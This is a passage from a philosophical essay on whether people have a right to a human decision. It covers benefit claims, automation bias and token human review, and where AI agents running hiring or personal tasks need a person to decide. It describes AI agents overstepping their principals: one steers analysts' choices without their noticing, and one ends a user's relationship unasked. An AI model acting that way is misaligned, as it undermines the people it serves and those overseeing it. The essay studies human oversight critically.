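The table shows how the break-even point moves if one of the assumptions changes.

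| Change to the example | Software does less harm if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 weeks' income |
| Software gets 7.5 per cent wrong instead of 5 | 0.25 weeks' income |
| Software never makes a mistake | 4 weeks' income |
| Only the 40,000 claimants it refuses mind a machine deciding | 3.75 weeks' income |
| Officials take ten weeks longer, and each week's wait costs a claimant a fifth of a week's income | 3.5 weeks' income |

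Delay matters more here than accuracy. The wait adds two weeks' income to the break-even point because it affects every claimant, while the software's greater accuracy helps only three in a hundred. Where software is neither more accurate nor faster than officials, the break-even point is zero, so even a tiny loss of dignity would be a reason to prefer officials.

The third row shows the limit of the outcome objection. Officials make mistakes in eight of every hundred claims, so even perfect software could prevent only those eight. Someone who valued having an official decide at five weeks' income could keep officials however good the software became.

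Higher stakes increase *h*, but on Susienka's view they also increase *d*, because people are owed a human judgement only where their fundamental interests are involved. If both double, the answer stays the same, so higher stakes don't automatically favour the machine. But *h* can surely grow faster than *d*. If a hospital's mistakes killed patients, hardly anyone would accept 3,000 more deaths to spare 100,000 people the indignity of having a machine decide.

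The figure of 3,000 is also a net total. The software might avoid 6,000 of the officials' mistakes but make 3,000 new ones, and the people it newly wronged would have their own complaint. The total also gives wrongly paying someone the same weight as wrongly refusing someone. If the software were better only at catching people who weren't entitled to benefits, the agency would save money, but no claimant would gain anything in return for the loss of dignity.

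### Does fair procedure need a human?

In 1976 the United States Supreme Court made a similar calculation in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit without first giving him a hearing. The court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake, how far an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It decided that the government could hold the hearing after stopping the payments.

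The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the court had treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. He later developed a dignitary theory of due process. He observed that people distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly, and argued that a fair procedure protects their self-respect. On this theory, the woman could legitimately complain about even a correct refusal, and *d* would be more than a matter of taste.

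But Mashaw's theory supports a hearing more than a human decision-maker. The values he thought procedure should protect include equality, predictability, transparency, privacy and participation. Software can treat like cases alike more reliably than a hundred different officials can, and a claimant may find it less intrusive. Only participation clearly favours a human, and only if the woman needs someone who can recognise her demand for fair treatment, as defenders of answerability think. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of the American disability programme, Mashaw thought that good management could do more for claimants than individual hearings and appeals.

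Losing a benefit can also be an indignity. A dissenting justice in Eldridge's case noted that after the payments stopped, the family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. An agency that puts someone through this by mistake harms their dignity far more than one that uses a machine to refuse them correctly. Critics can therefore cite dignity as a reason to use a more accurate machine, even if it is also a reason to insist on a human.

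### Dignity as a limit

A defender of the dignity argument may refuse to weigh a human decision against better outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights are side constraints, meaning that we may not violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations of other people's. The German Constitutional Court reasoned this way when it refused to weigh the lives of airline passengers against those of people on the ground. If people have a right of this kind to a human decision, nobody may override it to prevent 3,000 mistakes, just as nobody may convict an innocent man to prevent a riot.

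This reply works less well in a benefits office. In the German case, hijackers would have killed the people on the ground, while the state would have killed the passengers. A benefits agency makes its own mistakes, so using officials doesn't let it blame wrong refusals on someone else. A defender might answer that the agency doesn't intend its mistakes, whereas handing the decision to a machine is deliberate. That is true, but an agency that knowingly chooses the less reliable method can't treat the extra mistakes as bad luck.

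Recognition respect makes the difficulty worse, because part of respecting someone as a person is taking care not to ruin her life by mistake. Patients would hardly feel respected by a hospital that kept using a less accurate cancer test because its doctors preferred to read the slides themselves. The woman may be owed an official's attention, but she is also owed reasonable care to get the answer right. Once the software is better, these demands conflict, and calling one of them a constraint doesn't explain why it should take priority.

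### When there is no right answer

The sum is valid only if each claim has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether the woman can walk 50 metres, but whether she is "unable to work" is less definite. There may be no correct answer to whether a prisoner deserves a pardon, in which case a machine can't be more accurate than a person. A governor who grants a pardon is deciding how merciful the state will be, and the next governor may reasonably decide differently.

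Outcomes can't count against human judgement in such a case, because deciding which outcome is better requires the same judgement. For example, the federal judges' 52 per cent counts as failure if a judge's job is to apply the law as written. But Posner and Saran mention a long tradition in which judges properly bend rules for moral reasons, and suggest that on this view a perfectly rule-bound AI could endanger the rule of law.

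In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI decides the cases. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, must welcome Judge.AI if it interprets texts better than most judges, and that anyone who doesn't is not really a textualist. This doesn't follow, because someone can believe that a statute means what it says and also that a defendant should hear this from a person.

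Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, and so can appear to answer the original question while answering a different one. For example, an agency that wanted to prove its software accurate might start by replacing "unable to work" with a score it could check. Language models need such scores less because they can read a doctor's letter or a diary of symptoms, but an agency still needs some measure of success.

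Volokh's panel offers a way to keep the vaguer question of whether the claimant is really unable to work. Experts could grade a sample of decisions on that question, and software could learn to match their best judgements. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even if the software correctly predicted a good judge's ruling, it would do so from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. That might make it unreliable in an unusual case. But if it has already proved reliable, the remaining objection is to how it reaches a result, and a critic will ask why the woman should accept more mistakes for that reason.

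The panel also shows how limited this reply is. Humans must set the standard, as Moor thought, but they can do so by deciding a sample of the claims and leaving the rest to software. The lack of a right answer gives people a reason to decide every case only when each decision partly sets the standard, as with pardons.

### Choosing the machine in advance

Suppose the agency asked people, before any of them became ill, whether they would want officials or software to decide their claims. If they cared mainly about getting the right answer quickly, they would choose the software. Critics can then argue that using the software respects claimants because they would have agreed to it.

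But some of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted the doctor when the computer had the better record. Most people's willingness to accept the software doesn't count as consent from someone who would have refused it. Hypothetical consent is weak even from those who would have accepted, since the agency could easily ask them.

Volokh suggests starting with arbitration, in which the parties to a contract agree on who will settle their disputes. Businesses might choose an AI arbitrator because it is quicker and cheaper. Consumer groups could test it on sample cases before endorsing it. A benefits agency could similarly tell each claimant how often officials and software make mistakes and how long each takes, and let her choose between them.

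If 20,000 of the 100,000 claimants chose an official, the agency would expect 1,600 mistakes in their claims and 4,000 in the rest. That is 600 more than if the software decided everything, but the extra mistakes would fall on people who had accepted the risk. Nobody would lose a home for the sake of someone else's dignity. (Taxpayers would still bear the cost of any benefits that officials wrongly paid.)

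The choice has to be a real one. A claimant with no savings can't wait ten weeks for an official if the software answers today, so she would choose the software whatever she thought of it. Human decisions would go to wealthier claimants, leaving poorer ones with the software. The agency could prevent much of this by paying claimants a provisional benefit while they wait. A state that believes people have a right to a human decision should expect to pay for this.

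### Absolute, weighted and waivable rights

On an absolute view, a human must make the decision, no matter how many more mistakes this causes or what the person affected wants. Pope Leo's rule on lethal decisions and the Chinese court's rule on judging are both absolute in this sense. The outcome objection defeats the absolute view wherever there is a right answer that machines find much more often than people do. Defenders of the absolute view would have to tell a claimant whom an official wrongly refused that her loss was necessary to protect dignity, though she never asked for that protection.

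On a weighted view, a machine's decision wrongs people to some extent, but better results can justify it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say this about autonomous weapons. The view already counts mistakes, so the objection doesn't defeat it, but its defenders must say roughly how bad the wrong is. If the wrong is worth less than a day's income, a slight improvement in accuracy outweighs it, but if it is worth five weeks' income, no improvement does in the example above. Philosophers have written very little about the size of this wrong, though they have written a great deal about whether it exists.

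A right to a human decision survives the objection best if people can waive it, since any worse outcomes then fall mostly on those who keep it. Susienka's position is close to this. Volokh leaves room for another reason to keep human judges. He concedes that if the public won't accept a kind of judging as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject it. But he expects people to get used to AI judges, as they did to in vitro fertilisation. In American polls, support for in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 per cent in 1969 to 60 per cent in 1978.

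Waiver doesn't suit every decision. A father can't waive his daughter's interest in having a person decide where she will live. On Duff's theory, a burglar can't release his fellow citizens from their duty to condemn his crime themselves. The outcome objection is fairly weak in sentencing, because there is often no single correct number of years. It is much stronger when the court is deciding guilt, because that question has a right answer, and an innocent defendant has every reason to want whoever or whatever is most likely to find it.

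## Does adding a human reviewer give people what dignity requires?

A benefits agency that has promised people a human decision will probably keep its software and have an official approve each result. In the matched case, the official agrees with the software on every claim, so a conscientious official and one who signs without opening a file would leave identical records. On the recognition argument, however, they treat the woman very differently, because only the conscientious official has considered her situation and can take responsibility for refusing her. Research on human review suggests that many reviewers check too little, and that even careful ones can adopt a machine's conclusion without noticing.

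### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They may overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, or follow a faulty prompt without checking it against other evidence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55 per cent of the time, even when they had the information to avoid them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in doctors. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

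AI agents make checking harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent produces plans and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and wears users down with requests for approval. The paper also draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are badly prepared when they have to take over. An official who has spent five years approving the software's refusals may no longer be able to assess a spinal condition alone. Susienka worried about this loss of judgement mainly for officials and society, but it also harms any claimant who depends on the review.

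Reviewers may not know that they are failing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An agency therefore can't tell whether its officials review claims properly just by asking them or counting the files they open.

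### Blame without control

In March 2023 the ProPublica reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, refused claims. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process used simple sorting software, not AI, and that it concerned payment for treatment patients had already received.

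Many American states require a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds, and Cigna's doctors had signed these. But nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so according to the recognition argument, the patients were no better off than if the software had sent the letters alone. They were arguably worse off, because a doctor's signature implies that the doctor has thought about the case.

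A human reviewer's signature also gives people someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human protects the technology, and the company behind it, by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent.

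In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while a safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone. She bears some blame, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to monitor a machine for hours when she rarely had to intervene.

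A benefits official with two minutes for each file would be in a similar position. If the woman complained, the agency could point to his name on the letter. He would be worse off than the airline desk agent whom Vallor and Vierkant describe, who has to defend a decision she didn't make, because the agency's records would attribute this decision to him. The woman could be angry with him, but he couldn't give her any reasons of his own, and the arrangement would wrong them both.

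*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) suggests that an effective overseer needs the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. It argues that meeting these conditions amounts to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If so, an agency can't make someone responsible just by giving him a title. An official without enough time or authority can't reliably catch mistakes or bear the moral weight of a refusal in Susienka's sense.

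### Does human review make decisions better?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. He proposed requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and then submit their case to public review.

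Human review can even make results worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) summarises an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child-welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's bad advice, but it also describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

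Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether people would stop an algorithm from discriminating. They had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system gave it. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that, in interviews, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness.

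These professionals rejected the advice almost half the time, so unlike Cigna's doctors, they were judging the applicants for themselves. But their judgement didn't protect anyone from discrimination. Human review can therefore provide a real human decision without making the outcome any fairer. A real human decision doesn't guarantee recognition respect either, because a reviewer can consider an applicant's case and still fail to respect her by holding her nationality against her.

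A token reviewer can also weaken a claimant's legal position. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, argues that token review can take a decision outside Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions, so that a human oversight requirement works as an exemption. Regulators don't accept token review, but a claimant may struggle to prove that a review was token.

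Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace many of these failures to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who worry about an algorithm add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combined system has faults of its own, such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role. Correcting errors and protecting the dignity of the person affected are different jobs, and a reviewer may do one well and the other badly.

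### Experts who adopt an agent's view

Even people who take an active part in a decision may get most of it from the machine. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end it. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs.

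For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect on that recommendation. But its randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that the agent influenced the final recommendation mostly through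 earlier choices.

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Both options were always defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. Working with it may even have helped. According to Ifeng's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6 per cent of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it. But the people who worked without it had reportedly chosen to, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

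The result is awkward for Susienka, who wants a person to endorse the decision as their own. Many of these analysts apparently did so, but most would probably have endorsed the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Similarly, an official might sincerely tell the woman that he had thought hard about her good days and decided they counted against her, even though he would have defended paying her if the software had recommended it.

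A defender can reply that a persuasive colleague might have had the same effect, and we don't say that people stop deciding when a colleague persuades them. This seems right if the official understood the argument and could have rejected it. He can then answer for the refusal with reasons he accepts, wherever he first heard them. But he can't tell the woman what shaped his judgement if he doesn't know. And if a hundred officials use the same software, a claimant who appeals from one to another may get the same opinion from both.

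The trial is a good example of the blurred boundary that *The right to human decision* warns about. A person signed every recommendation, so they would all count as human under a law based only on who made the final decision, even though coin flips had settled most of the choices behind them.

### Humans before, after and above the loop

In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), Jeremias Adams-Prassl treats the poor record of human reviewers as a reason to give up the general right to a human decision. He argues that EU lawmakers misunderstood the technical research on humans in the loop. He thinks this research doesn't support a general ban on automated decisions, even given the lawmakers' own aims, and that human intervention is sometimes counterproductive. He also doubts that a single rule can suit lending, health care, public services and employment, because a general rule is too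 vague to apply consistently and a detailed one won't fit every field. Courts and regulators in different EU countries already disagree about when a decision is solely automated.

By 2026 Adams-Prassl had concluded that the right fails to protect dignity too. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he allows that a human in the loop "might be a good start" but says that it often won't work. He would involve people at three other points:

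- Before the loop, the people affected would help to shape the system. Disabled claimants, for example, could discuss the criteria with the agency before the software applied them.
- After the loop, they could challenge individual decisions.
- Above the loop, someone would regularly review how the whole system was working.

This is a persuasive answer to error and bias. A review of 10,000 decisions can reveal a pattern that no official would notice in a single file. Consulting claimants also gives them some of the influence that the European Commission wanted to protect in 1990. But neither consultation nor a system-wide review involves anyone considering this particular woman, which happens only if she challenges the decision.

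The claim that the right has failed to protect dignity is also open to question. Cigna's doctors show that a law can require human review without helping the patient. That doesn't mean a better law would fail too, just as sham trials don't show that people shouldn't have a right to a trial. Adams-Prassl himself suggests that the law could completely ban the automation of particular decisions, such as ending someone's employment, and treats the EU's Platform Work Directive as a good model. So he and a defender of the dignity argument could agree that only a person should be allowed to dismiss a driver, and disagree mainly about whether everyone needs a general right.

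### Deciding before the machine does

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to make review more than a formality. The most thorough is to have officials reach their own decision before they see the software's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also gives the woman most of what she is owed under the recognition argument, because an official has to read her file and decide what should happen to her.

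It could answer much of the outcome objection too. At the agency with 100,000 claims, officials get 8,000 wrong and the software gets 5,000 wrong. Suppose they make the same mistake in 3,000 claims. They will disagree about 7,000 others, of which the officials got 5,000 wrong and the software 2,000. If a senior official decides these 7,000 and gets three-quarters of them right, 1,750 mistakes remain. Adding the 3,000 that nobody noticed makes 4,750, slightly fewer than if the software had worked alone. If the senior official got only half right, the total would be 6,500, so the method depends on how well people resolve disagreements.

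The agency would save no labour this way, since officials would still decide every claim. Careful work is also slow. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science task. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts often finished less because they broke the work into parts and examined what the agent had done. An agency that judged its officials by how many files they closed would discourage such careful work.

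Officials who decide before seeing the software's recommendation can still defer to it afterwards, as many analysts in the trial did. An official who thought the woman should be paid, but refused her only because of the software's recommendation, would struggle to justify the refusal. The agency could require a written reason whenever an official adopts the recommendation. This would help if officials wrote the reasons themselves, but the analysts' explanations suggest that many would reuse the software's.

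### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency could also slip false recommendations into officials' work and count how many they catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for people who review the work of AI agents, and points to two American precedents. Airport screeners see fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

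The test is especially useful in the matched case, where the software gives officials nothing to correct. A conscientious official and one who clicks through the files would both rightly approve every refusal, so only a planted error can distinguish them. If an official approved a planted refusal of a claimant with an obviously severe disability, it would show that he wasn't reading the files. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

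But planted errors mainly serve accuracy. An official can learn to spot a missing scan or an impossible date without thinking about what a refusal would do to the person. The tests might even discourage such thought, because if one file in fifty is fake, an official has a reason to read each one as a puzzle that may not involve a real person. Recognition respect requires an official to pay attention, and planted errors can show that he does, but they can't show that he is paying attention to the claimant.

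### Requiring an official to listen

A rule that a named official must hear the claimant before refusing her serves dignity more directly. She can make a moral demand of someone who can still act on it, and he learns what losing the benefit would mean for her. The software could still approve claims by itself, so the agency would need hearings only for people it was about to refuse. If 40,000 people needed hearings and each hearing took an hour, including time to read the file, the work would occupy about 25 full-time officials for a year.

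Hearings may or may not make decisions more accurate. The woman might mention that her specialist saw her on a good day, but an articulate claimant might also talk an official out of a correct refusal. In the matched case, the hearing wouldn't change the result, so its only value would be in how the agency treated her. If the dignity argument is right, it would still be reasonable to hold one.

Unless the official has the power to approve the claim, naming him only creates a "moral crumple zone", where he takes the blame for a decision he couldn't change. He also needs to know why the software recommended a refusal. Popescu Ljungholm argues that the right to be heard is empty when nobody can know the basis of a decision, since people can't reply to reasons they haven't seen.

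### Building work around human judgement

*To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes "non-delegable junctures", stages of a task that stay with humans however capable the agent becomes. It proposes these instead of asking people to watch machines for mistakes, because people's attention fades when a system is nearly always right. Its example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort interviews and other texts into themes. Humans choose the background knowledge, refine the categories as they work, and check the interpretations by discussing them. One agent helps develop the method and another applies it, so the agent doing the sorting can't quietly change the categories.

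This would work well for the standards that benefits software applies. Officials would write the criteria and revise them after seeing cases they handled badly, which would prevent much of the drift in concepts that Robbins fears. But if people were involved only at these stages, the software would still refuse the woman without anyone having thought about her, as it would under a programme director who meets the tracking and tracing conditions.

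The agency could involve an official in every case that might end in a refusal, but the trial with the analysts suggests that he shouldn't come in only at the end. If an agent has already chosen which specialist to consult, which month of the diary to count and which of two letters to believe, the official may have little left to decide when he rules on whether the woman is unable to work. He would have to make at least the choices on which her claim depends, and someone would have to work out in advance which choices those are.

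## What would reserved decisions mean for autonomous AI agents?

The benefits software produces a single refusal, so a legislature that wants a human to decide knows where in the process to put one. An AI agent chooses its own steps, which is much of what makes agents useful. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless taxis would never work if passengers had to specify every action on the way. But whoever sets the goal then doesn't know which choices the agent will face, or which of them will determine what happens to a person.

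A rough test for finding these choices, based on the recognition argument, is that a step needs a human if it ends, or nearly ends, an identified person's chance of something important and the people in charge could have done otherwise.

### An agent that fills a job

Suppose a charity that runs hostels tells its agent to hire a night manager by the end of the month, and 400 people apply. It's debatable whether a job matters enough for the dignity argument to apply. Pope Leo mentioned employment, but Susienka's list of high-stakes cases might not include it, and most applicants can apply for other jobs. The table assumes it does matter enough.

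| Step | What the agent does | Is there a reserved decision? | What stopping for a human involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | Chooses the requirements and where to post them | No, because nobody has applied yet | A manager approves the requirements |
| Yes-or-no questions | Drops 60 people who lack a work permit or a driving licence | Not for the permit, which the law requires, but yes for the licence, which the charity could waive | Someone considers those who fail only on the licence |
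| Shortlist | Invites 20 of the other 340 | Yes, for the 320 it doesn't invite | Someone reads each application before the agent closes it |
| Interviews | Chooses questions, times and deadlines | Yes, if one of these choices ends an application | The agent refers anyone who is about to drop out |
| Offer | Picks one of the 20 | Yes, for the other 19 | Someone considers all 20 and chooses |
| Rejection letters | Writes and sends them | No, if a person has already decided | A named person signs them and deals with replies |

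The requirements an agent puts in a job advert can affect who is rejected. Suppose the agent asks for a driving licence because all the previous managers had one. An applicant whose epilepsy prevents her from driving then fails a yes-or-no question. Employers call these "kill questions", according to *Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report on hiring by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. The ICO doesn't count the result as a decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. That seems right for a question about work permits. But the agent chose the licence rule, and nobody at the charity asked whether this applicant could do the job without driving.

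Most of the reserved decisions arise at the shortlist, although the agent may never record a rejection, because it invites 20 people and the rest hear nothing. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO thought their software only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees every applicant's answers along with a red, amber or green score. He reads the green ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though he made the final click. It also doesn't count setting the scoring weights as human involvement, because people did that before anyone applied. Susienka could say the same of the director who approved the benefits software.

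An agent arranging interviews can end a person's application through a choice that seems administrative, such as setting a deadline for replies. It might email an applicant at eleven at night and give her 24 hours to respond. If she is working a double shift and misses the deadline, the agent moves on to the next name.

Stopping for a human means the agent keeps every application open, hands over the whole file and waits. At six minutes each, the charity's 320 applications would take someone 32 hours. Large employers say they can't do this. The ICO gives the example of a company with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, which at the same rate would take 1,000 hours, or about 27 weeks of one recruiter's time. But that is only ten hours for each person hired, less than a third of what the charity would spend, so the number of applications is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

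An agency can let software approve benefit claims but never refuse them, because paying one claimant doesn't stop it from paying another. This doesn't work for a job or a donor kidney, which can go to only one person. When the agent offers the post to one finalist, it turns down the other 19, so the charity has to reserve the offer for a human as well as the rejections.

British law doesn't require any of this, since employers may now automate these decisions if they provide safeguards. The public may not object much either. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs and warier of online behavioural tests. But most applicants are rejected at the filtering stage.

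### When one agent hands the task to another

Before making the offer, the charity's agent asks a background-checking company's agent about the favourite. That agent passes part of the work to a third, which searches court records and finds a fraud conviction under the same name and year of birth. The third agent reports a possible match. The second can report only "cleared" or "not cleared", so it reports "not cleared", and the charity's agent moves on to the runner-up. Each agent did roughly what it was asked, and nobody decided to reject the favourite. Even if the conviction was his, no one considered whether a fraud from fifteen years ago should matter for this job.

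In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, researchers at Google DeepMind describe this danger using the "zone of indifference", a term from management theory for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain of agents, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding pass from agent to agent. The researchers want agents that can question an ambiguous request or ask for a human, and stricter controls on irreversible steps. These measures would probably have caught the mistaken "not cleared", but an agent that asks good questions still doesn't give the applicant a person's attention.

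The law mostly deals with who is responsible. In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO lists unclear responsibilities along the supply chain as one of the new risks, but holds that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar warning from a Dutch regulator a month later. The charity would therefore have to answer for the mistake, which helps the applicant if he finds out about it.

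*The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission online forum, considers what people should not delegate to agents. In a reply to a reader, Valente argues that an agent should need its user's explicit permission each time it starts another agent. This would be impractical for large tasks. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and nobody could have thought about 10,000 requests.

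An old legal maxim suggests a simpler rule, that a delegate may not delegate further without permission. If the charity's agent has no power to reject applicants, it can't give that power to other agents. Whatever those agents send back is then evidence for a recruiter to consider. This helps only if they report "possible match on name and year of birth" rather than "not cleared", and if the applicant has a chance to explain.

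A chain can include people too. Ride-hailing software already assigns work to drivers, and an agent could hire someone online to click "reject" 320 times. That person would carry out every rejection, but on the agent's instructions. The person who makes a reserved decision must have authority over the agent, and the agent must not be able to instruct or replace them.

### What administrative law teaches

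Governments have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs how Congress delegates to expert agencies and how courts check them. He focuses mainly on using AI to govern AI, such as to decide when a company must test a model for danger, but several of his lessons also apply to the hiring agent.

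Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The instruction "Fill the job by the end of the month" hardly gives an AI agent one, since it doesn't specify what makes a good night manager or which requirements the agent may relax. On especially important questions, courts expect Congress to delegate explicitly. By analogy, permission to "deal with the applications" would not include permission to reject anyone.

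Agencies must also give their true reasons, not a plausible justification they thought of later. Caputo suggests that AI systems should have to give reasons too, and that researchers may eventually understand a machine's reasons better than courts understand an agency's. For now, the charity would need a record made during the hiring, and even that might leave out something that influenced the agent.

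These rules are meant to keep the delegate faithful to whoever gave it power. They would satisfy the charity's trustees, but an applicant could still complain that nobody had considered her. Caputo suggests that some areas should perhaps be non-delegable, such as setting critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. But his reason is their significance for human life, and he would also accept rules designed by AI under close human supervision.

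An older American case is closer to the applicant's complaint. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City objected that the agriculture secretary had fixed their charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself. A recruiter could sensibly divide work with an agent in the same way, letting it gather and summarise applications and then reading them herself. But in 1941, in the same dispute, the court said that judges should not probe how the secretary had reached his decision. American law thus required officials to consider the evidence, but courts largely declined to check whether they had, and most human review has the same weakness.

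### Agents that act for their user

A personal agent usually does what its user wants, but other people may still have grounds to object. Suppose Anna has lived with Tom for six years and tells her agent to end the relationship. She has made the decision, and the agent only chooses the words and the moment. Tom can complain that she owed him a conversation, as he could if she had sent a friend. He has questions and reproaches that only she can answer. She wronged him by how she told him. If they had been on only one date, he would have much less to complain about and might even be relieved.

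Now suppose Anna only asked the agent to reduce the stress in her life, and it decided to send Tom the message. This is worse for Tom, because Anna never considered him. If she knew the agent might do this, she has wronged him. If she didn't, most of the blame probably belongs to the company that let its product end relationships without asking the user. The agent has also spoken for Anna without her consent. She can take the message back, but Tom may not believe her.

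*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, rates conversations by how much the user gives up. One sign of a "moderate" problem is that the AI writes important personal messages or a dating profile with little input from the user. The scale measures what happens to the user, while the recognition argument also concerns the person who receives the message.

Refusing medical treatment is different, because patients don't owe hospitals a hearing. If Anna has decided against an operation and her agent tells the surgeon, the agent wrongs no one. If the agent declines the operation on its own because her recovery would clash with a work deadline, she may lose something important without having thought about it. But the agent was working for her, so the dignity argument hardly applies. Her best complaint is that the hospital accepted the refusal without checking that she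 had made the decision herself.

English law lets people refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, but only in a signed and witnessed document. Someone else may sign for the patient if the patient is present and directs it. Patients can therefore delegate the signature without delegating the choice, and hospitals could hold AI agents to the same rule.

### Should some choices stay with the user?

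Valente proposes a "non-delegable core", a set of actions that no agent may take on its own, however capable it is and even if the user agrees. His examples include starting or ending significant relationships, irreversible medical decisions, high-stakes public statements, binding contracts, and irrevocable payments above a limit that the user sets. He thinks people make themselves who they are through such actions. If an agent told to "handle my inbox" commits its user to a financial arrangement, she hasn't made that decision herself, even though she authorised the agent.

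The list needs work. Buying a train ticket creates a binding contract, so the rule on contracts would stop agents from doing some of their most ordinary jobs. If users can set the payment limit, they can set it so high that they consent to almost any payment. Valente also leaves relationships out of the minimum he thinks EU law should contain, although they gave him his clearest example of an action that makes us who we are. The omission is understandable, since few people would want a regulator to police how couples separate.

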